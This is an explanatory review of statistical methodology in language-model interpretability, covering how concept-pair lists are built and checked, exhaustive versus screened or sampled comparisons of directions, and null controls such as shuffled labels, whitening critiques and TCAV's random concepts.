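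Human checks can find pairs that express the wrong thing, provided the researchers report the results for each concept. *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well language models understand grammatical constructions, used 896 automatically generated items. Three native English speakers judged each item, and the majority chose the intended answer for 97 per cent of them. For one construction, the conative (as in "she kicked at the ball"), the figure was only 68 per cent, which you can't see from the overall average.

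The most elaborate recent list is Rosetta Concept Pairs, which covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, sarcasm, deception, urgency and "exfiltration" (moving data out of a system without permission). *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used the list to study how concept directions change from layer to layer. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its second version withdrew several claims made in the first. A companion preprint, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), reports fixing seven of the concepts before the analysis and adding the other ten later.

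Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the pairs, with about 12 contributing to each topic on average. For each concept and topic, the contributing models independently wrote pairs of passages on the topic, one that strongly expressed the concept and one that did not. Henry kept a pair only if all the contributing models agreed on which passage expressed the concept. This produced 250 pairs for each concept, except exfiltration, which had 249.

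Requiring unanimous agreement only removes mistakes that the models make independently. If they all make the same mistake about the task, they will agree on the wrong pair. Henry acknowledges that the list might reflect how language models typically write about a contrast rather than the concept itself. Comparing the list with pairs written by people would help settle this, but Henry has not done so.

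Henry did have 31 raters check a sample of 180 pairs, roughly 4 per cent of the list, and they made 540 judgements. Fourteen of the 17 concepts had a validity rate of at least 76 per cent, but only 119 of the 180 pairs (66 per cent) counted as clean on the first pass. The validity rates for individual concepts are imprecise because the sample had only about ten pairs for each.

The three concepts that did worse were causation and deception, both at about 63 per cent, and moral valence at 45 per cent. None of the ten moral valence pairs reached the threshold for a clean pair, which required at least two raters to agree. The passages that were supposed to be morally neutral often described something morally bad, so they still expressed a moral judgement.

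### Why a probe cannot detect an antonym

A toy example shows why this problem is hard to find automatically. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the passage makes a moral judgement and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for neutral.

| Passage | Activation |
|---|---|
| morally good | (1, 1) |
| morally bad | (1, −1) |
| morally neutral | (0, 0) |

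Subtracting neutral from good gives the direction (1, 1), where the first number represents the presence of a moral judgement. Subtracting bad from good gives (0, 2), because both passages make a moral judgement and the first number cancels out. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, yet a probe can separate either pair perfectly. Its accuracy shows that the two sets of passages differ, but not whether they differ in the intended way.

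The researcher would find the problem by also testing the probe on neutral passages, because they fall in the middle of the direction from bad to good. But someone would first have to identify the neutral passages, which is the step that went wrong.

Henry's results fit this explanation. A trained probe did unusually badly on deception in all six models Henry tested, which suggested a problem with the labels. It did not do unusually badly on moral valence, even though moral valence had the worst human ratings. Automatic checks can catch some other faults. Henry found that about 72 per cent of the original exfiltration pairs had reversed labels. This limits a probe's accuracy, because similar passages have opposite labels. It would also reverse the average direction and shrink it to about 44 per cent of its proper length, since 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44.

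Antonyms are a problem only for some claims. The direction from male to female is supposed to run between two poles, and a direction from morally bad to morally good is also legitimate if the researcher describes it that way. When Henry left out the three weak concepts, causation, deception and morality, the main comparison between layers came out the same, with one method ahead in 69.2 per cent of cases. But the results for those three concepts don't show where a model represents their presence.

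Some methods compare each concept with many others instead of with an antonym. *ExpertLens* (2025) takes its negative examples for "cat" from the texts for all the other concepts on the list. Henry describes a similar approach by Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged the activations for stories about each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The drawback is that every direction depends on the whole list. If the list included "kitten", some of the negative examples for "cat" would be about cats.

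### What an inclusion rule should contain

A written inclusion rule should let another researcher rebuild the list without asking questions. It needs to include the source of the concepts and examples, the filters, the reasons for excluding a concept, the minimum number of examples, and how to handle near-synonyms.

POOLBENCH is a good model for most of this. Agarwal took the passages from 20 public datasets, required at least three subject areas for each concept, and removed duplicates. Passages had to be 300 to 500 tokens long, except those for toxicity and deference, whose sources contain shorter texts. Each concept has 700 positive and 700 negative passages for training, and 300 of each for testing. Agarwal's exclusion rule left a concept out of the main statistical ranking if a more flexible classifier beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 on the accuracy measure, but the concept's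 scores still appeared in the tables. This affected six of the 17 concepts in two of the three models.

The rule should also explain how the researcher made the negative examples, because this can matter as much as the choice of concept. For seven of the concepts in POOLBENCH, Agarwal made the negatives by rewriting the positive passages without the relevant words. For the other ten, the negatives came from different sources than the positives. The six easiest concepts for the probes, such as academic tone and computer code documentation, were all among those ten. The five on which the probes did little better than chance, such as causation and hedging, all had rewritten negatives. Agarwal concludes that the models represent the difficult concepts poorly. But the easy concepts may also have been easy because their positive and negative passages came from different sources.

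Near-synonyms need a rule because they produce related directions that teach the reader little. The researcher can merge them, or keep both and mark the pair as expected to be related. Human ratings are a better basis for this decision than the cosine between their directions in the model under study, which is the outcome being measured. *ExpertLens* uses a published set of 3,000 word pairs that people rated for similarity, and a researcher could set a cut-off on such a scale before looking at the model.

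For the 27 concepts, a simple rule might read:

- **Source:** every concept in the table that Park and colleagues published, with its word pairs.
- **Filter:** both words must be single tokens in the model.
- **Number of examples:** at least ten word pairs. In LLaMA-2 this removes five concepts and leaves 22, which form 231 pairs.
- **Near-synonyms and overlaps:** set aside any two concepts that share a pole, such as "add" to "adds" and "add" to "adding". This removes 26 pairs and leaves 205.
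- **Exclusions:** none after the researcher has computed the cosines.

Plural, comparative and the failed direction from a thing to its parts all stay on the list. Researchers can no longer apply this rule blindly to LLaMA-2, because the heat map is public and anyone choosing the minimum of ten could have looked at it first. They could still apply it to a new model, where the filter might leave a different number of concepts. With 205 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.05 would still give about ten false positives, so they also have to report every pair and correct for the number of tests.

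## When is it possible to test every pair?

A computer can calculate the cosines for all 205 pairs that pass the rule in a fraction of a second, so there is no reason to report only some of them. Exhaustive enumeration means testing and reporting every pair on the candidate list. This stops researchers from choosing pairs within the list, so they can't present the highest cosine as a prediction while leaving out the other 204.

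Even when a study tests every pair, the researcher still chooses the list, the layer and the measure. Suppose the 27 directions came from activations in LLaMA-2, which has 32 layers, and the researcher considered both the ordinary and the rescaled cosine. There are then 64 possible heat maps of 351 pairs each. A paper can include every pair in the heat map it prints, but the researcher may have picked that map because it looked best among the 64.

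The preprint *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports full matrices of cosines between steering vectors for different cues in a prompt, with each vector at its own selected layer. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and a fourth aligned with none of them. The paper also reports the layers. In this comparison and another across datasets, the vectors that failed to align all came from very early layers, between the first and the seventh. The fourth vector's low cosines may therefore reflect its layer rather than a separate mechanism for handling that cue.

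### Reporting the whole matrix

For the running example, a good report would contain the full matrix, a histogram of the 351 cosines with the headline pair marked, and a file of the exact values, since these are hard to read from the matrix's colours. If the headline pair is plural and comparative at 0.04, the histogram will show how many other pairs lie as far from zero. Three or four would do so by chance, so readers could see that ranking fourth is unremarkable, whereas a table of only the five strongest pairs would make the same result look like a discovery.

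Readers also need to know what counts as a high value. The diagonal of a cosine matrix is usually uninformative, because every direction has a cosine of 1 with itself. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a preprint on emotion directions in a speech model, instead builds each direction twice, from separate halves of its ten speakers, and puts the cosine between the two versions on the diagonal. Anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 and 0.59. A cosine of 0.60 between two emotions is therefore about as high as the cosine between two estimates of the same emotion. Sadness was more distinct, and its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its highest cosine with another emotion.

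About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared when the two directions came from different speakers. Splitting the word pairs for each of the 27 concepts would allow a similar check, although each half of the pronoun-to-possessive list would contain only two pairs.

### Neurons, languages and stories

Some studies have gone through much longer lists of pairs. In *ConceptTracer*, a short demonstration paper, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) gave records from a hospital emergency department to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, and looked for neurons that respond to particular diagnoses. Each pair consists of a neuron (a single number in the activations) and a concept, rather than two concepts. They took 192 neurons from each of TabPFN's 24 layers, or 4,608 in total. With 660 diagnostic codes, that makes about 3 million pairs.

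They scored each pair in two ways. Saliency measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has the diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to that diagnosis:

selectivity = saliency for this diagnosis / sum of the neuron's saliencies for all diagnoses on the list

Knauer and colleagues compared the scores with those from shuffled labels and corrected for the number of tests. They found that fewer than 1 per cent of the 4,608 neurons (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective for specific diagnoses.

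Knauer and colleagues also tried sparse probes, which may use only a few neurons, and these missed the most selective pairs. They take this as a sign that finding such pairs requires an exhaustive search. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because they judged both methods by the two scores that the exhaustive search uses to rank pairs. A sparse probe selects neurons that together predict a diagnosis well, so it may skip a highly selective neuron that adds nothing to the others. Still, a researcher who relied on sparse probes would have reported different neurons.

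Searching every layer mattered because the best pairs came from early, middle and late layers. But the results still depended on the list of diagnoses, which had three levels of detail, with 24 broad categories, 282 narrower ones and 354 specific codes. A neuron that responded equally to everything would have a selectivity of 1/24, or 4.2 per cent, on the broad list and 1/354, or 0.3 per cent, on the most specific one. As expected, the significant pairs split into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad categories.

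In the workshop paper *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the method of Park and colleagues to the four most widely spoken Germanic languages and the four most widely spoken Romance ones. They built a direction for each of the 28 pairs of languages, such as English to French. They also included three concepts that are not about language, such as male to female, which gave them 31 directions and 465 pairs of directions. They printed the full heat map for each of three language models.

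Two contrasts that share a language are related simply because they are computed by subtraction, like the verb forms among the 27 concepts. If the eight languages were all equally different from one another, the cosine between two such contrasts would be 0.5 or −0.5. Of the 378 pairs of language contrasts, 168 share a language, and these would probably make up most of a table of the strongest pairs. In the full matrix, a reader can set them aside and look at the other 210.

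Most of those 210 pairs were close to perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of independence, because vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular after rescaling. They focus on the exceptions, which they say follow known similarities between languages. They also found that contrasts involving German were related to capitalisation, which makes sense because German capitalises its nouns. They judged these patterns from the heat map, without a formal test, but the map shows every pair, so readers can at least check the patterns themselves.

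In their next experiment, Marinov and colleagues tested whether the directions work on ordinary text by comparing Wikipedia passages in two languages at a time, but they show results for only four of the 28 language pairs. All four pairs are drawn from English, French, German and Spanish, for which they had a published bilingual lexicon. They relied on Google Translate for Dutch, Swedish, Italian and Portuguese, so these comparisons leave out the directions that were probably noisiest. They also acknowledge that their list of languages is limited to Indo-European languages written in the Latin alphabet.

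Even a complete search can mislead if the paper prints only the top of the ranking. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies a small language model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, which form 1,178,880 pairs. The researchers ranked the pairs by cosine and by a new interaction score, which measures how much one feature adds to the input of a neuron where another feature dominates. They averaged the score over its nonzero values in a sample of 10,000 tokens.

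The two rankings use the same features and differ only in the measure, yet their top pairs had almost nothing in common. Pairs with high cosines were mostly near-duplicates, such as a feature for the comma after "Once upon a time" and another for the comma after "One day", with a cosine of 0.9992. Pairs with high interaction scores also included features with different meanings that affect the same neurons, such as one for opening phrases and one for words that describe nostalgic settings. In a crosscoder trained the standard way, the 20 strongest pairs by cosine and the 20 strongest by interaction didn't overlap. In another, trained with a penalty that discourages interactions, the two lists shared one pair, "liked" and "loved".

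In the table of interactions for the standard crosscoder, one feature, which responds to conflict and plot twists, appears in all 20 pairs. Its partners include features for "the", "She" and the full stop at the end of a sentence. The 20 pairs may amount to a single finding, that this feature is unusually strong when it is active. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a single-author preprint, also reports hubs, features that recur across many pairs, in an exhaustive search over circuits. Printing the number of times each feature appears among the strong pairs would make a hub obvious.

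The crosscoder researchers also used the scores without relying on the top of the ranking. They grouped all 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their interactions. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five others belonged with them. It chose correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

### What enumeration costs

A list of n directions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

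| List | Pairs | Time at one second per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 27 concepts | 351 | 6 minutes |
| 957 WordNet concepts | 457,446 | 5 days |
| 16,384 SAE features | 134,209,536 | 4.3 years |
| 65,536 SAE features | 2,147,450,880 | 68 years |

The times in the table are for interventions. Cosines take far less computation because the vectors are already stored. One graphics processor can compare every pair of 16,384 features in seconds, and the 134 million results take up about half a gigabyte. But the cosines for the 128 trillion pairs from the SAE for GPT-4 would fill about 500 terabytes.

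An intervention requires running the model. To test whether two features interact, the researcher removes each one separately, then removes both and checks whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Each feature needs only one separate run, but every pair needs its own joint run. At a thousand runs per second, a laboratory could test 134 million pairs in about 37 hours. With 30 prompts per pair, it would take about 47 days. Whether an exhaustive search is possible therefore depends on the budget as well as the length of the list, and few academic groups could afford a search of this size.

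Order can matter too, because replacing feature A with feature B is a different intervention from replacing B with A. This doubles the number of pairs to test. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, kept the list short enough to try every ordered swap. They found 12 SAE features for male first names in their fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and 30 maths problems about men. They put each name into each problem and swapped its feature for each of the other 11, which made 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 runs.

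They tested whether swaps work better when training pushes SAE features towards right angles. With the strongest push, the new name appeared in the model's answer about 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without the push. Because they ran every swap among the 12 names, they couldn't have picked out the names that swapped well. They did choose the 12 features, the 30 problems and the strength of the inserted feature. They tried strengths between 10 and 500 and settled on 200 because the model was good at dropping the old name at that strength. The percentages are averages over all the swaps, so they could hide a name that nearly always fails, which a 12-by-12 table of success rates would show.

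### Screening first

When there are too many pairs to intervene on them all, researchers often shorten the list with a measure that takes little compute, then intervene only on the pairs that remain. This can work well for finding examples, but it can't show that the rejected pairs have no effect.

In a preprint with preliminary results, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how much a cosine screen would miss. They studied triples instead of pairs: a feature present before a layer, a feature the layer adds, and a target feature present afterwards. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, they removed the added feature and counted the effect as strong if the target feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect.

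When the added feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, the effect was strong in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 14.5 per cent overall. But in 88.0 per cent of the triples with a strong effect, neither the added feature nor the earlier feature had a cosine that high with the target, so a researcher who screened at 0.7 would have missed them. A threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1 per cent.

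Even these figures leave out effects that were not tested. Three SAEs with 33,024 features each form about 36 trillion triples, so Droste and colleagues used a separate screen to choose which to test. They kept the most active features for each token, which gave 199 million candidates, and then removed those with too little data. Cosine missed 88.0 per cent of the effects among the triples that remained. In a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, and cosine missed 53.6 per cent of the strong effects.

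Screens based on a feature's activity have a similar weakness. Ordinary prompts vary a network's activations in only some directions. If an intervention pushes the activations in another direction, two networks that give identical answers to every prompt could still respond differently. In the preprint *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that under broad conditions, no score calculated from only activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of such an effect.

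They give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They acknowledge choosing this example after seeing the results, so their overall figures are better evidence. Across four combinations of model and SAE, a linear probe correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. That is worse than tossing a coin, probably in part because the probe read only the last token and so predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

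A better screen uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each activation. It takes little compute, because one backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation. For single features, Guo and colleagues found that predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases.

Gradients are less useful for finding interactions. A gradient treats the network as if it were linear around the current activations, so it predicts that removing two features will have exactly the sum of their separate effects, and the predicted interaction is always zero. Testing features one at a time also misses interactions. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the model answer "Paris". Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so a screen for features that matter on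 their own would drop both, and the researcher would never try removing them together.

### Drawing pairs at random

A random sample of pairs avoids these blind spots, because every pair has the same chance of being in it. It can tell the researcher how common an effect is, with a known margin of error. If a proportion p of the n sampled pairs show the effect, the 95 per cent margin is approximately:

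margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 400 pairs and a proportion of one half, the margin of error is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points either way. At a proportion of 5 per cent, it is about 2 points. The margin is almost the same whether the 400 pairs come from a list of 457,446 or 134 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. At one second each, the interventions on 400 pairs take less than seven minutes.

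Finding no effects in 400 pairs doesn't mean that there are none. If 0.75 per cent of all pairs had an effect, the chance of drawing 400 pairs without one would be 0.9925⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so rates up to about 0.75 per cent are still plausible. Among 134 million pairs, that rate would mean about a million pairs with an effect.

Random samples are also bad at finding hubs. The plot-twist feature in the crosscoder appears in 1,535 of the 1,178,880 pairs, or about one in 768. A random sample of 400 pairs would have a 59 per cent chance of missing it.

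Sampling features instead of pairs is convenient when the measure takes little compute. Miller and colleagues estimated how much the directions in their SAE overlapped by drawing 1,024 of its active features at random, comparing every pair among them, and repeating this 100 times. Each draw contains 523,776 pairs, but they all come from the same 1,024 features, so they provide much less information than that many independent pairs would. Applying the formula above to them would make the margin far too small. Miller and colleagues avoided this mistake by basing their error bars on the variation between the 100 draws.

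A researcher can also use a sample to check a screen. Suppose a screen keeps 10,000 of the 134 million pairs, and the researcher intervenes on all of those and on 400 random pairs from the rest. If 20 of the 400 show the effect, then about 5 per cent of the rejected pairs do. That is 6.7 million pairs, so the screen has missed nearly all the pairs that show the effect. If none of the 400 shows it, the researcher can report that the effect is rare among the rejected pairs, but not that the screen caught most cases, because a million or so rejected pairs might still show the effect, about a hundred times as many as the screen kept.

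## What should a chosen pair be compared with?

Reporting all 351 cosines shows how each pair compares with the other 350, but it doesn't show what the same analysis would produce if the network had learned nothing about the concepts. If the method gives low cosines for any two lists of words, a complete matrix of low cosines isn't evidence about what the network learned. The researcher can check for this by running a null control, which is the same analysis on material where the claimed effect should be absent, such as random words or an untrained network.

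Null controls matter most when the claim is that two concepts are unrelated. In the plural and comparative example, the researcher looked for a cosine too far from zero to be due to chance. By contrast, Park and colleagues cited cosines close to zero as evidence that language models represent certain concepts at right angles to each other. But random directions in thousands of dimensions also have cosines close to zero, so a successful prediction can look the same as a meaningless result. Other researchers raised this objection in 2024.

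### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without changing the other. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes the vectors for causally separable concepts perpendicular.

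That definition doesn't tell a researcher how to calculate one. In practice, Park and colleagues estimate it from the model's vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here u and v are two concept directions. Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each number in the vectors varies across the vocabulary and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions in which the vocabulary varies most. Transforming every word vector first and then using the ordinary inner product gives the same result:

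g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

In this formula, γ(y) is the vector for the word y and μ is the average vector over the vocabulary. The transformation, which statisticians call whitening, makes the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

Whitening is useful because it turns angles into correlations. The cosine between two directions in the whitened space equals the correlation, across the vocabulary, between words' positions along those directions. If knowing a word's gender doesn't help you predict its language, the correlation is zero and the two directions are perpendicular. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) assumed that causally separable concepts are independent in this way, and used this assumption to derive the formula from the definition.

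In their 2025 paper on WordNet, Park and colleagues extended the idea to hierarchies. Making a text more about animals should not change whether it is about a mammal or a bird. The vector for "animal" should therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They calculated the cosine between the two across the hierarchy of 593 noun concepts and found values close to zero.

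### Joy, sadness and nonsense

In the blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues argued that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran Park and colleagues' published code on two new sets of words. The first set contained emotions, and the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. The second contained five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated objects, and showed the same geometry as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed this geometry when Golechha and colleagues replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones.

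They blamed whitening and the number of dimensions. If there are no more word vectors than entries in each vector, and no word vector is a linear combination of the others, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Suppose a model has only two words, "joy" at (3, 1) and "sadness" at (3, −1).

1. The cosine between them is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.
2. The average square of the first entries is 9 and that of the second entries is 1. The average product of the two entries is 0.
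3. Whitening divides each entry by the square root of its average square, so the first entries shrink by a factor of 3 and the second stay the same. The words move to (1, 1) and (1, −1).
4. Their inner product is now 1 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular.

These steps don't depend on what the words mean. The example leaves out the subtraction of μ. Subtracting it would give each pair of words a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is very close to zero for a realistic vocabulary.

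Once the word vectors are perpendicular, even an invented hierarchy will pass the test. If four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then a broad category containing all four words has the vector (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and a narrow one containing the first two has (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from broad to narrow is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the broad vector whatever the four words are.

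Real models don't meet the condition. Gemma-2B, the model in the WordNet study, has about 256,000 token vectors with 2,048 entries each, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. For this case, Golechha and colleagues relied on the fact that random vectors are nearly perpendicular. That argument is incomplete because a trained model's vectors aren't random.

Whitening itself fills much of the gap. The preprint *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists identities that hold exactly when a researcher whitens vectors with their own covariance. Among them, the average squared length is always n, and the whitened vectors always have the same variance in every direction. If the whitened vectors also have equal lengths, it follows that the typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two different words is:

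√((k − n) / (n(k − 1)))

When k equals n, this is zero, as in the example with two words. For Gemma-2B, it is 0.022, almost exactly the value for random directions. The arithmetic therefore guarantees a low average cosine between words, so finding one isn't a discovery about the model. Individual pairs can still stand out, as the verb forms and languages did among the 27 concepts.

Golechha and colleagues made a similar point about the claim that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a geometric shape. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, which random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do.

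Their nonsense categories and random vectors are better controls than their emotion words. The emotion words also form a hierarchy, with joy and sadness under emotion, so Park and colleagues' theory predicts some of their geometry. The nonsense categories and random vectors contain no hierarchy for the theory to explain.

### What survives

The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' WordNet paper includes three controls that address the same problem, though it doesn't mention this critique. The first replaces each concept's parent in the hierarchy with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines are then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the original result isn't a by-product of high dimensions.

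Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial, and a short calculation shows why. Let c be the vector for "mammal" and r the vector for an unrelated concept, and suppose they are perpendicular and equally long. The inner product of c − r with r is then −‖r‖², and the length of c − r is √2‖r‖, so the cosine between c − r and r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. It is far from zero only because r appears in both vectors.

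In the second control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich". This keeps the word lists and the set of vectors but removes the link between them. The cosines stayed near zero, as the critics would expect. Park and colleagues traced this to the overlap between the lists, since every word under "mammal" is also under "animal". Their appendix proves this in the same way as the four-word example, using a meaningless category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

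For the third control, they estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the words for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those for "animal". The cosines from the real vectors stayed near zero, while those from the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2. This is close to the expected cosine of −0.24 for perpendicular word vectors when the narrow category has half as many words as the broad one.

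This is the most informative of the three controls. The real result holds up under it because words for animals share part of their vectors, so two different samples of animal words give nearly the same direction. However, this doesn't show that the model arranges hierarchies at right angles. If the vector for "mammal" is the shared animal part plus an extra part, the two parts will be nearly perpendicular by default, because in 2,048 dimensions most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one.

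Two other results hold up better because they don't rely on cosines near zero. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words and measured how far the remaining words lay along it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. For most noun concepts, the remaining words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the vectors were shuffled, the remaining words also averaged about 0. Concepts with the same parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", had clearly positive cosines, which disappeared after shuffling. Both results are good evidence that related words share directions in the trained model.

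The paper's intervention experiment measures the same geometry again, so it adds less than it seems to. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. At the last layer, the change for any two words is the inner product of the added direction with the difference between their vectors, whatever the text. The experiment also covers only three pairs of concepts, tests the directions on the words that produced them, and has no random baseline.

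In a further check, Park and colleagues skipped the whitening, and the hierarchical cosines were no longer near zero. They take this as a sign that the causal inner product is the right measure, but a critic could take it as a sign that whitening creates the effect. Whitening can be useful in either case. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no meaningful features. But even if a transformation helps to reveal categories, a near-zero cosine may still be uninformative. Marinov and colleagues nevertheless read near-zero values as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

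### What each control holds fixed

The controls in this dispute remove different things, which is why some of them agreed with the claim and others didn't.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | What it means if the effect remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts: lists of unrelated words | the network, the method, and the size and overlap of the lists | shared meaning | the method produces the effect for any lists |
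| Shuffled labels | the words and their vectors | the link between each word and the concept | the effect doesn't depend on the concept |
| Other concepts matched for word frequency | the network, the method and the frequencies | the meaning under study | frequency may explain the effect |
| Random directions with the same covariance as the activations | the overall shape of the network's space | any link to particular words | the shape of the space may explain the effect |
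| Untrained network | the architecture, the texts, the labels and the method | everything learned in training | the inputs and architecture are enough |

A sensible start would be to compare the cosine of 0.04 between the plural and comparative directions with cosines from word pairs matched for frequency. The researcher could replace "album" and "albums" with two unrelated nouns that are equally common, do the same for the other 62 plural pairs, and compute the average direction. If many lists built this way give directions with a cosine of 0.04 or more with the comparative direction, the result may have little to do with plurals.

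Random directions with the right covariance would test a different explanation. The earlier p-value of 0.01 assumed that directions spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If nearly all the variation were instead spread evenly over 400 of them, the standard deviation of a random cosine would be 1/√400 = 0.05, and unrelated directions would reach 0.04 about 42% of the time. This kind of control can also support a finding. The preprint *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compared concept directions with matched random directions in 17 models. In all 17, the concept directions in the activations lay less in the high-variance part of the space than the random ones did. In the unembedding vectors of four models, concepts showed the opposite pattern.

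The researcher can shuffle the labels by randomly choosing whether to reverse the subtraction in each pair, so that some differences run from plural to singular. The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. The four pairs for pronoun to possessive allow only 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, and reversing all four subtractions changes only the cosine's sign. The p-value for a two-sided test therefore can't be below 2/16, or 0.125, however strong the relationship is.

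Any control has to go through every step of the original analysis, because the steps can produce effects of their own. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* gives an example with 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions. The points' distances from the centre should have had a standard deviation of 0.707, but after whitening it was 0.649, only because the covariance was estimated from those same points. The study therefore compares its real data with artificial data that have the same covariance and go through the same steps.

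### Random concepts in image classifiers

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which uses random examples to test whether a concept such as stripes matters to a network's recognition of a class such as zebras. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for striped images from those for random images, which gives a direction for stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's confidence in the label "zebra".

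A linear classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" is an arbitrary set of images. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random images. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, the value they expected from a meaningless direction. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, but they set that number at two. At the resulting threshold of 0.025, 351 tests could still produce almost nine false positives on average. The paper also shows only results that passed the test, so readers can't see how many concepts failed.

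The larger problem is the comparison with exactly 0.5. Suppose an arbitrary set of images gives an average score of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. With 500 runs, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so the score is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and highly significant. But all 500 runs used the same concept images. Repeating the training shows that the score is stable for those images, but doesn't measure how much it would vary between arbitrary sets of images.

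*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) found that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100 per cent on the concepts it considered. The rate fell to zero when the study used a permutation test instead. This test repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept images and the other images, finds a new direction each time, and compares the real score with the scores from the shuffled labels. The set of concepts was limited, so these rates don't establish how often either test would fail on other concepts.

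Later work on TCAV often builds the comparison from random concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains classifiers to separate one random set of images from another, then tests whether the real concept's average score differs from the average for these random directions. The random average is often very close to 0.5, but researchers can measure it instead of assuming it. The number of random images still limits the test, because the usual procedure, described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), divides them into separate sets, one for each run. With 1,000 images, a researcher could do 10 runs with 100 images each or 100 runs with only 10 each.

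### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, and the study became a popular warning about false positives in neuroscience.

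*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a preprint, uses the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its first example is BERT, an older Google language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Without a correction, many were significant at 0.05. The researchers expect a correction to remove these weak correlations, as it would have for the salmon.

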